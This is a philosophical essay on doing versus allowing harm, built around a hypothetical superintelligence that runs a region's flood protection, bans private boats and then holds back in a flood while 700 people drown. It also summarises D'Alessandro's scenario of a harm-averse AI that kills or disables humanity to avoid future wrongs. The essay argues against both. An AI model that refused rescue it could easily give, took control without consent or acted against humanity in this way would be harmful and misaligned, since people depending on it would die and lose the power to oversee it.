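A state's decisions also indirectly affect who gets killed. If it raises the tax on cigarettes, some shops close, some people move to another city, and one of them is murdered there. Perhaps a state is so involved in everything that happens in a country that it shares responsibility for every killing there.

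Hosein answers that this would prove too much, because churches, banks and sports clubs also influence who gets killed. So does a man who accidentally trips a passenger at an airport, if she misses her flight and someone murders her while she waits for the next one. We don't hold him responsible for her death, partly because it is so remote from what he did and partly because we normally attribute a killing to the person who chose to kill. Others share responsibility only if they took part in certain ways, for example by encouraging the killer or deliberately supplying him with a weapon. Hosein's example is the Sudanese government, which armed the Janjaweed militia for its raids in Darfur.

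A superintelligence that runs the police could use this reply when it fails to stop a murder. Hosein also holds that a state doesn't authorise whatever it fails to prevent, especially if it holds back out of respect for people's rights, and the superintelligence holds back out of respect for people's freedom. But Sunstein and Vermeule point out that a state that never punished a certain class of murders would be hard to tell apart from one that authorised them. Similarly, a superintelligence that announced a month without policing in one town would be hard to tell apart from one that authorised murder there.

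The reply is less useful in a flood, because a river doesn't choose anything, so there is no one else between the superintelligence's decision and the drownings to take the blame. The deaths weren't remote either, since they followed within hours and the superintelligence had forecast them.

The superintelligence could point to other people's choices, such as the council's decision to cut its rescue crews. But a council that cuts a budget doesn't choose to drown anyone, so its part in the deaths is unlike a murderer's. In a note about seat belts, Hosein allows that responsibility can be shared in a weaker way. If a state doesn't require seat belts, more people will die, but the state is less responsible for those deaths than for killings of its own, because each driver could have worn one. Similarly, residents who sold a boat they were free to keep bear some responsibility for being without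 one, but residents who kept their boats ashore on the superintelligence's orders do not.

A ruler that loses this excuse is still not killing when it holds back, but it has a weaker defense for allowing deaths in a flood than for allowing a murder.

### Tied hands

The next argument comes closest to the case of the superintelligence. States restrict self-help, that is, people protecting themselves or others without the authorities. A citizen may not take back a debt by force, punish a thief or use more than limited force against an attacker. Hosein imagines a divorced mother who has good reason to think her son's father, who has custody, is abusing the boy. The situation resembles *DeShaney*, except that the mother might have rescued her son herself if the law had let her. Instead she has to call the authorities, who come too late.

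*Doing, Allowing, and the State* compares this with a private case. A man is coming at me with a baseball bat to break my legs. I could parry the blows with my cricket bat, but you tie my hands, and he breaks my legs. You seem to be complicit, even though you didn't break them yourself. If the state ties our hands by restricting self-help, it seems to be complicit too.

Hosein notes that the argument applies only to people who could otherwise have protected themselves or had someone willing to protect them. A person too disabled to fight back, or facing a much stronger attacker, loses nothing through a ban on self-help. In the flood case, the same is true of the 100 people whom nobody would have reached anyway.

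He then gives two replies. The first is that complicity in a danger doesn't make the duty to prevent it as weighty as the duty not to kill. Suppose five people are drowning because I gave a villain the harpoon he used to puncture their raft. I have an especially strong obligation to save them, but I still may not drive over the man in the road to reach them. This limit also applies to the superintelligence, but it doesn't excuse it in the eleventh flood, when nobody is lying in the road. In that case, only the especially strong obligation of someone who helped cause the danger still applies.

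Hosein's second reply is that a kidnapper wrongs us by restricting our liberty, whereas a state that limits self-help normally doesn't. One dominant enforcer can enforce everyone's rights more consistently and impartially than people could on their own, which makes each of us safer. The restrictions expose us to some risk, since the police sometimes arrive late, but the state imposes this risk fairly and on everyone, for a benefit that everyone shares. He argues that if the state doesn't wrong us by exposing us to the risk, it doesn't wrong us when the harm occurs, and so it isn't complicit in the harm.

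During the first ten floods, the superintelligence could have said much the same about its ban on amateurs' boats. Amateurs got in the way of its craft, and nobody drowned while they stayed ashore. If one craft had broken down in the seventh flood and a family had drowned, the ban might have contributed to their deaths without wronging them.

This justification doesn't apply to the eleventh flood, when there were no rescue craft for amateurs to get in the way of. By then the ban only made people less safe, and its benefits in the first ten floods didn't depend on keeping it in the eleventh. Hosein discusses the risks of a protection system that is running but sometimes fails. He doesn't discuss an enforcer that keeps the restrictions and switches off the protection.

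Adapted to such an enforcer, his example resembles the case of the man with two nets. You tie my hands and fight off ten attackers with your own bat. When the eleventh comes, you step aside and leave my hands tied. You can hardly call the rope fair just because it was once part of an arrangement that made me safer.

Whether anybody authorised the superintelligence matters less than one might expect. Hosein explains the fairness of the state's restrictions by the security they bring, without mentioning a vote or a contract at this point. An uninvited ruler that really did make everyone safer might therefore be able to use the same explanation for a while. A critic would answer that a neighbour has no right to lock up everybody's boats, even if he is a superb lifeguard, and that the superintelligence was in the neighbour's position from the first day. On that view, it wronged people even while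 it was saving them, and it has been complicit ever since in any death the ban contributed to. If the region did authorise the superintelligence, the complicity begins when it stops protecting people and keeps the ban. On either view, it is complicit in the deaths the ban contributed to in the eleventh flood.

The verdict covers only people the boats would have saved. No one forced the council to cut its crews, so this argument does not apply to the resulting deaths.

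### Poisoned candy

Sunstein and Vermeule also rely on the fact that protecting people is a government's job. Robert Goodin had argued earlier that public officials are obliged to dirty their hands for the public good. A duty to help doesn't by itself show that failing to help is as bad as harming, since private people also have duties to help. To strengthen the argument, Hosein suggests that a state has special responsibilities to its citizens, which, like promises, are stricter than a general duty of charity. If I gave a lot to charity last year, I can decline to give today, but keeping a promise last year doesn't allow me to break one today.

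If the superintelligence has such a responsibility, it can't offset the eleventh flood against its record in the first ten.

Hosein still thinks the distinction holds, and he quotes an example from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. A father poisoned his eight-year-old son with Halloween candy to collect on the boy's life insurance. Moore imagines a mother who had no part in the poisoning but withholds the antidote because she has also insured her son's life. Parents have as strong a special responsibility as anyone, yet Moore finds the father more blameworthy than the mother.

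Many readers will share this judgement, though the case closely resembles Rachels's bathtub case, in which many people see no moral difference between the two villains. The judgement also does little to excuse the superintelligence, because Moore says that both parents should be guilty of murder. So even if doing harm is worse than allowing it, an agent with a special responsibility can merely allow harm and still commit one of the worst wrongs there are. The superintelligence has a far better motive than the mother, but then its defence depends on that motive, and the claim that it only allowed the deaths adds little.

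Hosein also has an argument that doesn't depend on our reactions to examples. A bodyguard fails in her duty equally whether she punches her employer or lets someone else punch him. A duty to protect someone therefore adds equally to the reasons to help him and the reasons not to harm him, so the balance between them doesn't change.

That reasoning assumes that the protector owes the same duty to everyone involved. Hosein argues that a protector with a special responsibility to only one group still may not harm outsiders to protect that group. If you give me theatre tickets in return for my promise to stab a stranger with my pen, I acquire no duty to stab her, not even one that her rights outweigh, because her body wasn't mine to trade. Similarly, Bob's bodyguard can promise to wade into a pond for Bob or step in front of a punch, since those promises concern his own body, but he can't promise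 to break a bystander's leg.

Hosein therefore concludes that people can take on special responsibilities only within the limits set by other people's rights against harm. Even if the bodyguard has some duty to break the leg, he argues, that duty is too weak, since police officers may not kill a bystander to save a witness they have promised to protect. Appealing to the ties between fellow citizens doesn't help either, because family ties are closer and we don't let people kill strangers to save their relatives.

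This principle applies fully to a superintelligence, and it may be the part of Hosein's case that people would most want to build into one. Even if a superintelligence has solemnly promised to protect a region, it must not open a sluice and drown a farm downstream to keep the region dry. Someone who agrees with Sunstein and Vermeule that allowing deaths is as bad for a ruler as causing them lacks this simple reason to forbid it.

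### Protection in return for obedience

Hosein mentions an old idea that would make protection a condition of rule. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people submit to a ruler to be safe. "The end of obedience is protection," he wrote, and subjects owe obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them. No agreement can take away their right to protect themselves when nobody else does.

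Hobbes was thinking of a ruler who had lost the power to protect, for example by losing a war, but the superintelligence still has that power and has decided not to use it. Read literally, his words might mean that its subjects must still obey. But if people obey for the sake of protection, they have no more reason to obey a protector that won't act than one that can't, and the fishermen may launch their boats despite the ban. Hobbes gives the families of the dead nothing more, because in his theory the subjects make the agreement with each other, and a ruler who fails them doesn't break an agreement he was never party to. His theory leaves open what the superintelligence owes the people on the roofs.

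In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines people without a government who pay private agencies to defend their rights. One agency comes to dominate an area, but a few independents prefer to enforce their own rights. The agency stops them from doing so against its clients when it considers their methods unreliable or unfair. Nozick thinks it may do this only if it compensates the independents for the disadvantage, a rule he calls the principle of compensation. In his example, society may forbid a man with epilepsy to drive because he might injure someone, but it should compensate him for the disadvantage.

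Nozick thought the cheapest way to compensate the independents would usually be to protect them. The agency would then defend everyone in the area, including people who had never signed up with it.

Nozick argued that an agency may have a right to forbid something provided that it pays compensation. This was his answer to an objection he anticipated, that the agency either has a right to forbid risky self-help and owes nothing, or has no such right and should stop forbidding it.

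Applied to the boats, this means the superintelligence had a right to keep the fishermen ashore only as long as it compensated them for the loss of rescue. When it held back in the eleventh flood, it stopped compensating them and so lost its right to enforce the ban. It can't make up for this with money afterwards either, at least not to the dead. This result is stricter than Hobbes's, and it comes from a philosopher who was deeply suspicious of duties to help others.

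However, the rule covers only people whom the agency forbids to protect themselves, so it fits a family with a dinghy better than an elderly neighbour who relied on the family to fetch her. It requires compensation for disadvantages, not for every loss. It also excludes people whose protector closed because customers preferred a better one. Nozick's dominant agency grows by attracting clients, and it owes its former competitors nothing for that. On his view, then, the superintelligence would owe rescue to people it had kept off the water, but those who lost their protection through the council's budget cuts would need a different argument for rescue.

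### Rule without consent

Under international law, an army that takes control of foreign territory owes the people there protection from the moment it is in charge. It has this duty even though they haven't agreed to its rule and it has usually promised them nothing.

The basic rule on occupation is article 43 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, a code of the laws of war. Once the legitimate power's authority has in fact passed to an occupier, the occupier must do everything it can to restore and ensure public order and safety. It must also respect the laws in force unless absolutely prevented from doing so. An occupier is therefore a caretaker, with little freedom to remake the society it controls. A superintelligence that let people drown to make the survivors more self-reliant would be doing something the rule was meant to discourage.

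The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 is more specific. Under article 55, an occupier must ensure that people have food and medical supplies, "to the fullest extent of the means available to it", and must bring supplies in if the territory doesn't have enough. Article 56 imposes a similar duty to maintain hospitals and public health, in cooperation with the local authorities. If supplies still fall short, article 59 requires the occupier to agree to relief from outside and to help it arrive. Under article 60, this relief doesn't release the occupier from its own duties. Article 63 also forbids an occupier to force changes on civilian organisations that run essential utilities, distribute relief or organise rescues if the changes would damage their work, apart from temporary measures for urgent reasons of security.

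These duties depend on what the occupier can do now, not on how well the previous government did. Under a similar rule, the 100 people whom the old services would have failed to save would have the same claim as the other 600, because the superintelligence had the means to reach all of them. The cause of the shortage doesn't matter either, because people whose crops have failed need food as much as people whose crops an army has burned.

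The International Court of Justice applied article 43 to violence by third parties in *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005). Ugandan troops had entered eastern Congo during the war there. The court said that Uganda was an occupier only where its troops had substituted their own authority for that of the Congolese government, and that their presence alone was not enough. It found that they had done so in the district of Ituri, where a Ugandan general had created a new province and appointed its governor. Uganda therefore had to protect the people of Ituri from violence and not tolerate violence by any third party. It was responsible for its own soldiers' conduct and for any lack of vigilance in preventing abuses by others, including rebel groups acting on their own account.

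So a murderer's free choice absolves the man at the airport but not an occupier. The court held Uganda responsible both for its own abuses and for failing to prevent other people's, but it kept the two separate and did not say that Uganda had committed the rebels' killings. A lawyer can therefore condemn a ruler for allowing harm without accepting that allowing harm is the same as doing it.

In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million, including $225 million for deaths, injuries and other harm to people. For harm in Ituri, Uganda had to show that a particular injury had not resulted from its failure as an occupier. If the same approach applied to the flood, the superintelligence would have to show that it could not have saved the 700, which it plainly can't. The families wouldn't have to prove which of them it could have saved.

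The court returned to the duties of occupiers in an advisory opinion on 22 October 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked what Israel owed to UN bodies and other organisations working in the occupied Palestinian territory, after Israel passed laws against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Israel had also stopped all aid from entering Gaza for more than two months that spring. The judges agreed unanimously that Israel, as an occupier, had to ensure that the population had the essentials of daily life, such as food, water, shelter, fuel and medical care. By ten votes to one, with Vice-President Julia Sebutinde dissenting, they added that Israel had to agree to and facilitate relief for as long as supplies were inadequate, including relief from the UN and UNRWA. Israel could inspect shipments for security reasons, but it could not suspend relief altogether on those grounds.

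Israel rejected the opinion as political. It said that it was meeting its legal obligations, and that it didn't have to work with UNRWA because Hamas had deeply infiltrated the agency. The court had found that Israel had not substantiated its claim that a significant part of UNRWA's staff belonged to Hamas. The United States also criticised the opinion. Advisory opinions aren't binding.

A more fundamental objection is that Israel did not occupy Gaza. The Israeli Supreme Court took this view in March 2025, when it dismissed a petition by human rights groups over aid. It reasoned that Israel lacked effective control of Gaza while Hamas could still fight and govern there, so the duties of an occupier did not apply. In territory it doesn't occupy, a party to a war need only let certain supplies through, and it may refuse if it has serious reasons to fear that the enemy will divert them. The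 International Court of Justice, by contrast, held that Israel kept duties in Gaza in proportion to the control it retained after withdrawing its troops in 2005, and that these duties had grown with its control since October 2023.

None of this law binds a superintelligence, which is not a state and has no army in the ordinary sense. The comparison with an occupier is also weaker if the region invited it in. But the dispute over Gaza shows how a superintelligence might respond if people tried to hold it to similar standards. It could claim that by holding back it had given up control, and that the region had governed itself since the morning of the flood. Under the Israeli court's approach, much would depend on whether anyone else could govern the region. The international court's approach would require looking at what the superintelligence still controlled. If it still operated the dams,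 commanded the former rescue crews and kept private boats off the water, it would have given up very little besides the rescues.

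## Whether a machine has a person's permission to stand by

A human bystander who shows that she merely allowed a death has much of her defence, because people may refuse many rescues that would require great sacrifice. Philosophers justify that permission by citing facts about people, such as that they have bodies and lives of their own. If those facts don't hold for a superintelligence, its defence is much weaker, even if it can show that it merely allowed some of the 700 deaths, such as those of the 100 people whom the old services would also have lost.

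### Why people may stand by

Quinn started from what it takes for a person's body to belong to them. Suppose a man is trapped on a road that rescuers must drive along to save five others. If morality treated killing and letting die alike, he would have a say over whether they drive over him only if he stood to lose more than the others stood to gain. His say would then add nothing, because the balance of losses and gains would already protect him. Quinn wrote, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the man's body would seem to "belong to the human community". For it to be his, his say must sometimes prevail over the greater needs of others. Quinn concluded that rights against harm must take precedence over rights to help.

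Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn's ranking of rights had no better rationale than ranking children's rights above adults', or rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half.

In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), Woollard summarises her own attempt to fill this gap. A laptop isn't really yours if other people may use it whenever they want, or if you must type up strangers' work on it whenever this would help them more than it would harm you. She calls the unwanted use causal imposition, because someone's behaviour interferes with what is yours, and the unwanted demand normative imposition, because you must use what is yours to meet someone's needs. Constraints against doing harm protect us from causal imposition, and permissions to allow harm protect us from normative imposition. Neither protection is absolute. Woollard thinks we must make substantial sacrifices in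 an emergency in which we are personally involved, as long as our bodies remain mostly ours to use.

Samuel Scheffler based the distinction between doing and allowing on responsibility instead of ownership. To hold yourself to a moral requirement, you have to see regulating your own conduct as your task. Regulating conduct is something you do, so you already give what you do special importance over what you merely allow. He then argued that moral requirements must reflect this difference. If morality required only that we make the best use of every opportunity to affect the world, our agency would be a tool for producing outcomes. But whether someone deserves blame doesn't depend on whether blaming her would produce the best outcome, so people who blame each other can't consistently see agency that way. Ben Bradley and Michael Stocker have criticised Scheffler's arguments. Even if his arguments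 succeed, they show that responsible agents need some distinction of this kind, but leave open how much harm an agent may allow.

### The duty not to harm

Quinn's argument is about the potential victim, Scheffler's is about the agent, and Woollard's is about both. The difference matters far more for machines than for human agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm observed in 2020 that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can. If we forbid harming people because of what they are, the prohibition applies equally to machines. But if we explain it by the agent's personal point of view, it might not apply to a machine that has no experiences.

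The victim's status can't be the whole explanation, though, because lightning kills people without violating their rights. The philosophers Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whose 2017 work Woollard discusses, place autonomous machines closer to natural disasters than to human agents. They reason that acting intentionally requires beliefs or desires, and that these require consciousness, which machines lack, at least for the immediate future. On their view, we can't blame such a machine and can only judge whether its effects are good or bad, so it would be best if machines always did whatever produced the best outcome. But they don't conclude that we should build machines to do this, because it is hard to see why deploying a machine that will kill someone is less wrong than killing her yourself.

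If the superintelligence's conduct is like the weather, its defenders can't appeal to the lower standard of justification that applies to agents who merely allow harm. We would have to judge its policy by the results, including 700 avoidable deaths.

Christian List takes the opposite view. He argues that a machine can have beliefs and desires in the same sense as a company can, and that engineers could feasibly design one to make moral judgements and bear moral responsibility. If he is right, constraints against doing harm apply to machines straightforwardly. A superintelligence that predicts deaths and gives reasons for not preventing them fits his description much better than a driverless car.

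Woollard doesn't think we have to settle this dispute first. She imagines a driverless car taking a passenger to hospital along a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The passenger will die if the car stops, but the car will crush the pedestrian if it carries on. It should stop, just as a human driver should, and the simplest explanation is that carrying on would be doing harm. Even if driverless cars aren't really agents, she thinks we may extend our practices to treat them as agents, and that the constraint against doing harm would then really apply to them.

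We could also treat some person as doing what the machine does, as we already do with ordinary cars. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to steer, the driver does harm although he doesn't move. On Quinn's narrower explanation of such cases, someone does harm through an object if he controls it and intends its harmful action. His example was a rescuer on a train who doesn't pull the emergency cord, because stopping for a person on the track would make him too late to save five others. Woollard answers that the frightened driver does harm without intending anything. And a man who watches a log roll towards his enemy, when he could block it with a stone, only allows the harm, even though he controls the log and intends the harm.

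Nobody stands in quite that relation to a driverless car. Woollard says in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* that we don't yet have a settled understanding of such cars' behaviour, and she thinks new conventions may have to specify who counts as doing what the car does. Sven Nyholm suggests that if people can still adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, we should see it as working under their supervision and hold them responsible. On his approach, a regional council that could overrule the superintelligence but left the ban on boats in place would share responsibility for the ban. If nobody could overrule it, there would be no supervisor to treat as the agent, and the families would have more reason to treat the superintelligence as an agent in its own right.

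### The freedom not to help

The permission to allow harm is harder to transfer to a machine. Woollard takes up a case from Geoff Keeling in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake, in which case the motorcycle will kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving them. Keeling presumes that requiring the car to intervene would be too demanding.

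Woollard supposes, without deciding, that killing the motorcyclist would be permissible, and that the car is empty. Requiring a human to do it might still be too demanding, but when there is only a car, it isn't obvious whom the requirement would burden. The programmers must already make the car respond ethically to such situations, and programming it to act takes no more agency than programming it not to. They might have a complaint if the law could punish them for the death, or if the programming were very difficult. Otherwise the main burden is damage to the owner's property.

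People may sometimes refuse to let others use their property, but Woollard thinks this freedom is much weaker than the freedom to refuse the use of their bodies. It also depends more on a society's conventions about what people may own and on what terms. She thinks it wouldn't be too demanding to let driverless cars onto the road only if their makers design them to minimise traffic deaths whenever possible. A region could have let the superintelligence take over its flood protection only on condition that it kept rescuing people. A superintelligence that took over without asking gave the region no chance to set that condition, so it can't easily object that nobody agreed to it.

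The flood case is easier than Keeling's because the superintelligence can send an empty rescue craft without killing anyone. A craft with people aboard is more like an occupied car that drives into the path of a crash to protect a pedestrian. The passengers don't have to do anything, but the car carries their bodies into danger. Woollard thinks their protection against demands then becomes a protection against being harmed in a particular way. The superintelligence could likewise refuse to send a human crew under a collapsing bridge because of the crew's right to safety. But that right gives it no reason to hold back an empty craft.

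A person may spend Saturday in her garden when she could be raising money to save strangers, because her time and her body are mostly hers. A superintelligence without experiences has no life of its own to protect, so it may have the full duty not to harm people without the ordinary freedom not to help them. It would then be wrong for it to open a sluice and drown a farmer, and also wrong to leave him stranded on his roof in a flood because it would rather do something else.

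The distinction between doing and allowing harm would still apply to machines. If Quinn is right that a victim's right not to be harmed is stronger than her right to be helped, that is true whoever the agent is. The superintelligence would still need a better reason to drown the farmer than to leave him on his roof. It would also keep any permission that depends on other people's needs. The mountain rescuer drives past Charlie to get two injured men to hospital, not to save her own time, and a machine could do so for the same reason. But a machine may lack the freedom to refuse help for its own sake.

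Defenders of the superintelligence could appeal to Scheffler, whose argument doesn't mention bodies. An agent that really regulates its own conduct by moral reasons might have to give special importance to what it does, whether or not it has experiences. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only conscious beings can use the distinction between doing and allowing harm. But an agent can give special importance to what it does and still have a demanding duty to help, so the reply doesn't entitle the superintelligence to stand by.

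### If the superintelligence has interests of its own

List thinks machines without conscious experience could have moral rights only in the way a university does. Such rights are derivative, meaning they exist because they serve the interests of beings who matter in themselves. Woollard finds this highly plausible. She sees no clear reason why it would serve those beings to give driverless cars a right over their own bodies that conflicts with a duty to minimise traffic deaths.

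The superintelligence's defenders might offer a reason that doesn't apply to cars. They could say that people are better off if it may decline to help, because a machine that had to prevent every harm would end up running everyone's life. The superintelligence would then have a derivative right to stand by, held for people's sake. But such a right extends only as far as it serves people, so it can't justify a refusal by itself. The defenders would still have to show that people gained enough from the eleventh flood to make up for the deaths.

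If the superintelligence does have experiences, and its life can go well or badly for it, Woollard's argument about ownership would seem to apply to it. If it had to spend all its capacity on rescuing people for as long as anyone needed rescuing, it would be entirely at their disposal, and it could reasonably claim some of that capacity for its own purposes. Many people would likewise say that a doctor whose patients never let her go home could claim some time for herself.

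Such a permission would help it very little in the flood case, where rescue takes it almost no effort. Even people, who certainly own their bodies, must save lives when it is that easy. A conscious superintelligence could perhaps decline to spend years preventing minor injuries, or refuse a rescue that would destroy part of its mind. If it needed time off, it could also arrange for others to cover for it, as lifeguards do. The difficult case would be one where it found rescue work miserable but remained the only one able to do it. We would then have to weigh its misery against people's lives, and its claim would be weaker because it had displaced the other rescuers.

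### An argument for doing nothing

A superintelligence might also claim that it should hold back because every intervention risks doing harm. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) shows that if we take this reasoning seriously, we should do as little as possible.

Ordinary actions have enormous effects that nobody can foresee. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. Everything that person does, including having children, follows partly from your drive. As a result, some people will die in car accidents that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and others will escape accidents that would have killed them.

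To show why this is a problem, MacAskill and Mogensen say that driving to the supermarket is much like rolling a pair of enchanted dice. You get a dollar for rolling them. A result below the average saves someone's life, and any other result kills someone. On standard non-consequentialist views, which hold that outcomes aren't all that matters morally, you shouldn't roll, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing.

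The argument depends on the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing and on a second asymmetry, that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to benefit people. MacAskill and Mogensen add that producing a benefit isn't better than allowing one. For example, if you have one dose of a drug, you should let someone else use it to save five people rather than use it yourself to save one.

Suppose a harm you do counts as −3, a harm you allow as −1, and a benefit as +1 whether you produce it or allow it. Suppose also that a distant effect is equally likely to be a harm or a benefit, whether you go out or stay at home. If you go out, the effect counts as your doing, and its expected value is half of −3 plus half of +1, which is −1. If you stay at home, you only allow it, and its expected value is half of −1 plus half of +1, which is 0. Each such effect adds to the case for staying at home. MacAskill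 and Mogensen think these effects so outnumber the foreseeable ones that they determine what we should do, which under the asymmetries would be as little as possible. They regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to argue against the asymmetries as people usually understand them.

The argument most restricts an agent whose every act affects many people. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action that alters 700,000 days of people's lives in any way has probably changed who is conceived. A trip to the supermarket may not reach that total, but a flood warning to a region of 700,000 people reaches it in one day. They also think the unforeseeable effects are especially important when someone saves a child's life, because everything the child and her descendants do follows from the rescue. A superintelligence that accepted the argument would have left people in the water in all eleven floods.

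A superintelligence asked to get out of the way might not be able to comply by stopping. In an example of Bennett's, an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate if you lie still. Lying still seems to count as killing her rather than letting her die, though MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure why. A superintelligence that runs a region's dams and keeps private boats off the water already affects people in a similar way. If it stopped making decisions but left the gates and the ban as they were, that would be hard to describe as getting out of the way.

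One reply is James Lenman's view that effects are morally irrelevant if even an ideally conscientious human couldn't foresee them. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to find a sensible rule for which effects count as foreseeable. If an effect must be above a certain probability to count, then pressing a button with a slightly lower probability of killing a million people would be as acceptable as pressing one with the same probability of killing one person. It would also be strange to judge a superintelligence by what humans can foresee.

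A better reply considers the risk to each person before the act. Driving to the supermarket is as likely to help any given person in the distant future as to hurt her, so it makes nobody's prospects worse. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh explores the view that where behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm in this sense, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. The paralysis argument depends on a difference in strength between these reasons. On this view, there is no such difference for ordinary errands, but there still is for pushing someone into a river.

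MacAskill and Mogensen had rejected an earlier idea of this kind because of an example of Kamm's. A community is considering buying an ambulance with an on-board AI that will make it impossible to stop for a pedestrian when running him over would save a larger number of patients. Everyone walks on the roads and may need an ambulance, so buying it could improve each person's chances. Buying it still seems wrong, even in a world where all vehicles drive themselves and the AI isn't a substitute for a human driver. This is a difficulty for the view that better prospects for everyone remove the constraint altogether. One possible answer is to assess the risk again when the ambulance approaches a particular pedestrian, because driving on then makes his prospects much worse. That would rule out the ambulance's behaviour without forbidding trips to the supermarket.

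Unruh's reply fits the flood case well. Sending rescue craft lowers the risk to everyone in the water, so the unforeseeable effects of their later lives give the superintelligence no special reason to leave them there. But if the superintelligence might one day stop its own rescues, banning private boats raises the risk to people who would have depended on those boats, so the reply does not answer the objection to the ban.

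MacAskill and Mogensen prefer instead to keep the asymmetries but accept a highly demanding duty to benefit people, with a focus on the long-term future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* lists the choices for non-consequentialists as staying paralysed, changing some core moral beliefs, or joining consequentialists in improving the long-run future. A superintelligence that chose the last option would have to justify holding back by showing that it was good for people in the long run, not by its wish to avoid causing harm itself.

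### Whether a strong rule against harming would make an AI safe

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI that gave enormous weight to not harming people would not necessarily be safe. Deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, seems a promising guide for AI because many versions require us to avoid doing harm. D'Alessandro focuses on a moderate version on which reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons to benefit, but not infinitely stronger. It might forbid killing one person to save another but permit killing one to save a million.

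He shows how an AI could reason from this principle to the conclusion that having children is wrong. If causing a new person's pains counts as harming her and causing her pleasures counts as benefiting her, then creating her is permissible only if the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms. In a typical life, the benefits may be greater, but not dramatically so. The paralysis argument leads to an even stronger conclusion, that nearly every kind of action is wrong.

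An AI that reached such a conclusion might switch itself off or refuse to help, and its owners would probably replace it. D'Alessandro is more worried about an AI that tries to stop itself from doing wrong later. It might expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to settle the galaxy or create vast numbers of digital minds. If it thought its duty was to commit as few wrongs as possible over time, it might decide to kill or disable the roughly 10 billion people alive now to avoid helping create 10²³ or more new beings. Several philosophers defend the principle that we should violate a few people's rights if we would otherwise violate more people's rights later.

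This scenario depends on a long series of assumptions, and many deontologists would reject at least one of them. D'Alessandro doesn't claim that deontologists are committed to endorsing human extinction. He expects that an ordinary person whose favourite theory seemed to recommend extinction would take this as strong evidence against the theory. He worries that we can't count on an AI to have the same common sense. He thinks Unruh's answer to the paralysis argument is correct, but an AI that followed a cruder principle couldn't rely on that answer.

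An absolute ban on acts that could cause serious harm would stop an AI from acting at all, because nearly everything it could do has some chance of causing such harm. The designers could instead ban only acts whose risk exceeds some threshold, but any threshold would be arbitrary. The rule also wouldn't help the AI choose between two banned acts if it had to do one of them. It would need to know, for example, that causing 1,000 deaths is better than causing human extinction.

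The flood case shows a more ordinary weakness in rules against harming. If the designers had told the superintelligence never to do harm, as Foot defines it, the superintelligence could have followed that rule while 700 people drowned. Foot would count both the ban on boats and the failure to send rescue craft as allowing harm. Woollard's account could count the ban as doing harm, but not the later refusal to send the craft. To require the rescue, the designers would also have had to give the superintelligence a duty to help.

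## When holding back can be justified, and how protection can be handed back

Even a superintelligence that is answerable for a death may have had a good reason to hold back. In the flood case, its reason is that people should run their own lives. This could mean that they should be free to refuse help, take risks or even do wrong, or that they should look after each other. These are separate reasons for holding back, and not all of them apply to a flood.

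### Refusing to be rescued

Consent is the simplest justification. If a woman on a flooded roof understands that she will probably drown and still waves the rescue craft away, the superintelligence may leave her there, as a doctor may stop a treatment that a patient refuses. It should stay close enough to ask her again, because she may change her mind as the water rises.

*In Answer to the Pauline Principle* defends God against the philosopher James Sterba's argument that a good God would not permit horrendous evils even for the sake of greater goods. It argues that the victims might themselves reasonably consent to their suffering. This defense helps a superintelligence much less than it helps God. If there is a life after death, God can ask the victims later whether they accept what happened to them, but nobody can ask the 700. And even if someone could reasonably have agreed to something,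 it doesn't follow that she did. When rescuers can't ask a drowning person whether she wants help, they assume she does, and they are nearly always right.

Consent is harder to trust when there is no other protector. Suppose the superintelligence will rescue only those residents who agree in advance that it may stay away whenever it thinks best. Nearly everyone would sign because they had nowhere else to go, so signing would not be evidence that they really agreed. The woman who waves the craft away is different. If she knows that nobody else can save her, she has every reason to accept help, so if she refuses anyway, she probably means it. But if she thinks the fishermen are on their way, the superintelligence must tell her that they aren't before it accepts her refusal.

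Suppose instead that 60% of residents vote for the superintelligence to stay away from floods. The majority can refuse rescue for themselves, but they have little claim to refuse it for the other 40%, or for children, because the superintelligence can rescue only the people who want to be rescued, with almost no burden on anyone else. By contrast, a community may vote to close its own lifeboat station, and the minority has to accept the result, because the station can't stay open only for those who want it. The vote on the superintelligence would also count for less if nobody had told the voters to expect 700 deaths, since after ten floods without a death they would have little idea what they were giving up.

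### People who choose a risk

Someone can also accept a danger without refusing help. *Why a Christian God would permit so much human suffering* argues that the suffering a benefactor imposes must not outweigh the benefits. Swinburne exempts suffering that someone could foresee when she freely chose to act, because the choice was then ultimately hers. His example is a criminal who knew that his crime carried a long prison sentence.

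This supports leaving people free to climb mountains or sail alone. A superintelligence that kept everyone on safe ground would prevent many deaths, but it would also take over people's lives. If a climber falls, though, her choice to climb gives the superintelligence little reason not to rescue her. She accepted the risk of a fall, but most people who fall want to be rescued. Some climbers may feel that guaranteed rescue spoils the climb, and they can tell the superintelligence in advance not to come.

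The exception covers few of the people in the eleventh flood. A family that built a house on low ground chose some risk, but if the superintelligence had always rescued people before, the risk they could foresee was a flood followed by a rescue. Their children didn't choose where to live.

### Wrongdoers and rivers

Respect for freedom is a more natural reason not to prevent harm that people do to one another. A superintelligence would have good reason to let some crimes happen, because stopping every assault at the planning stage would require it to watch everyone, most of them innocent, and act on guesses about their intentions.

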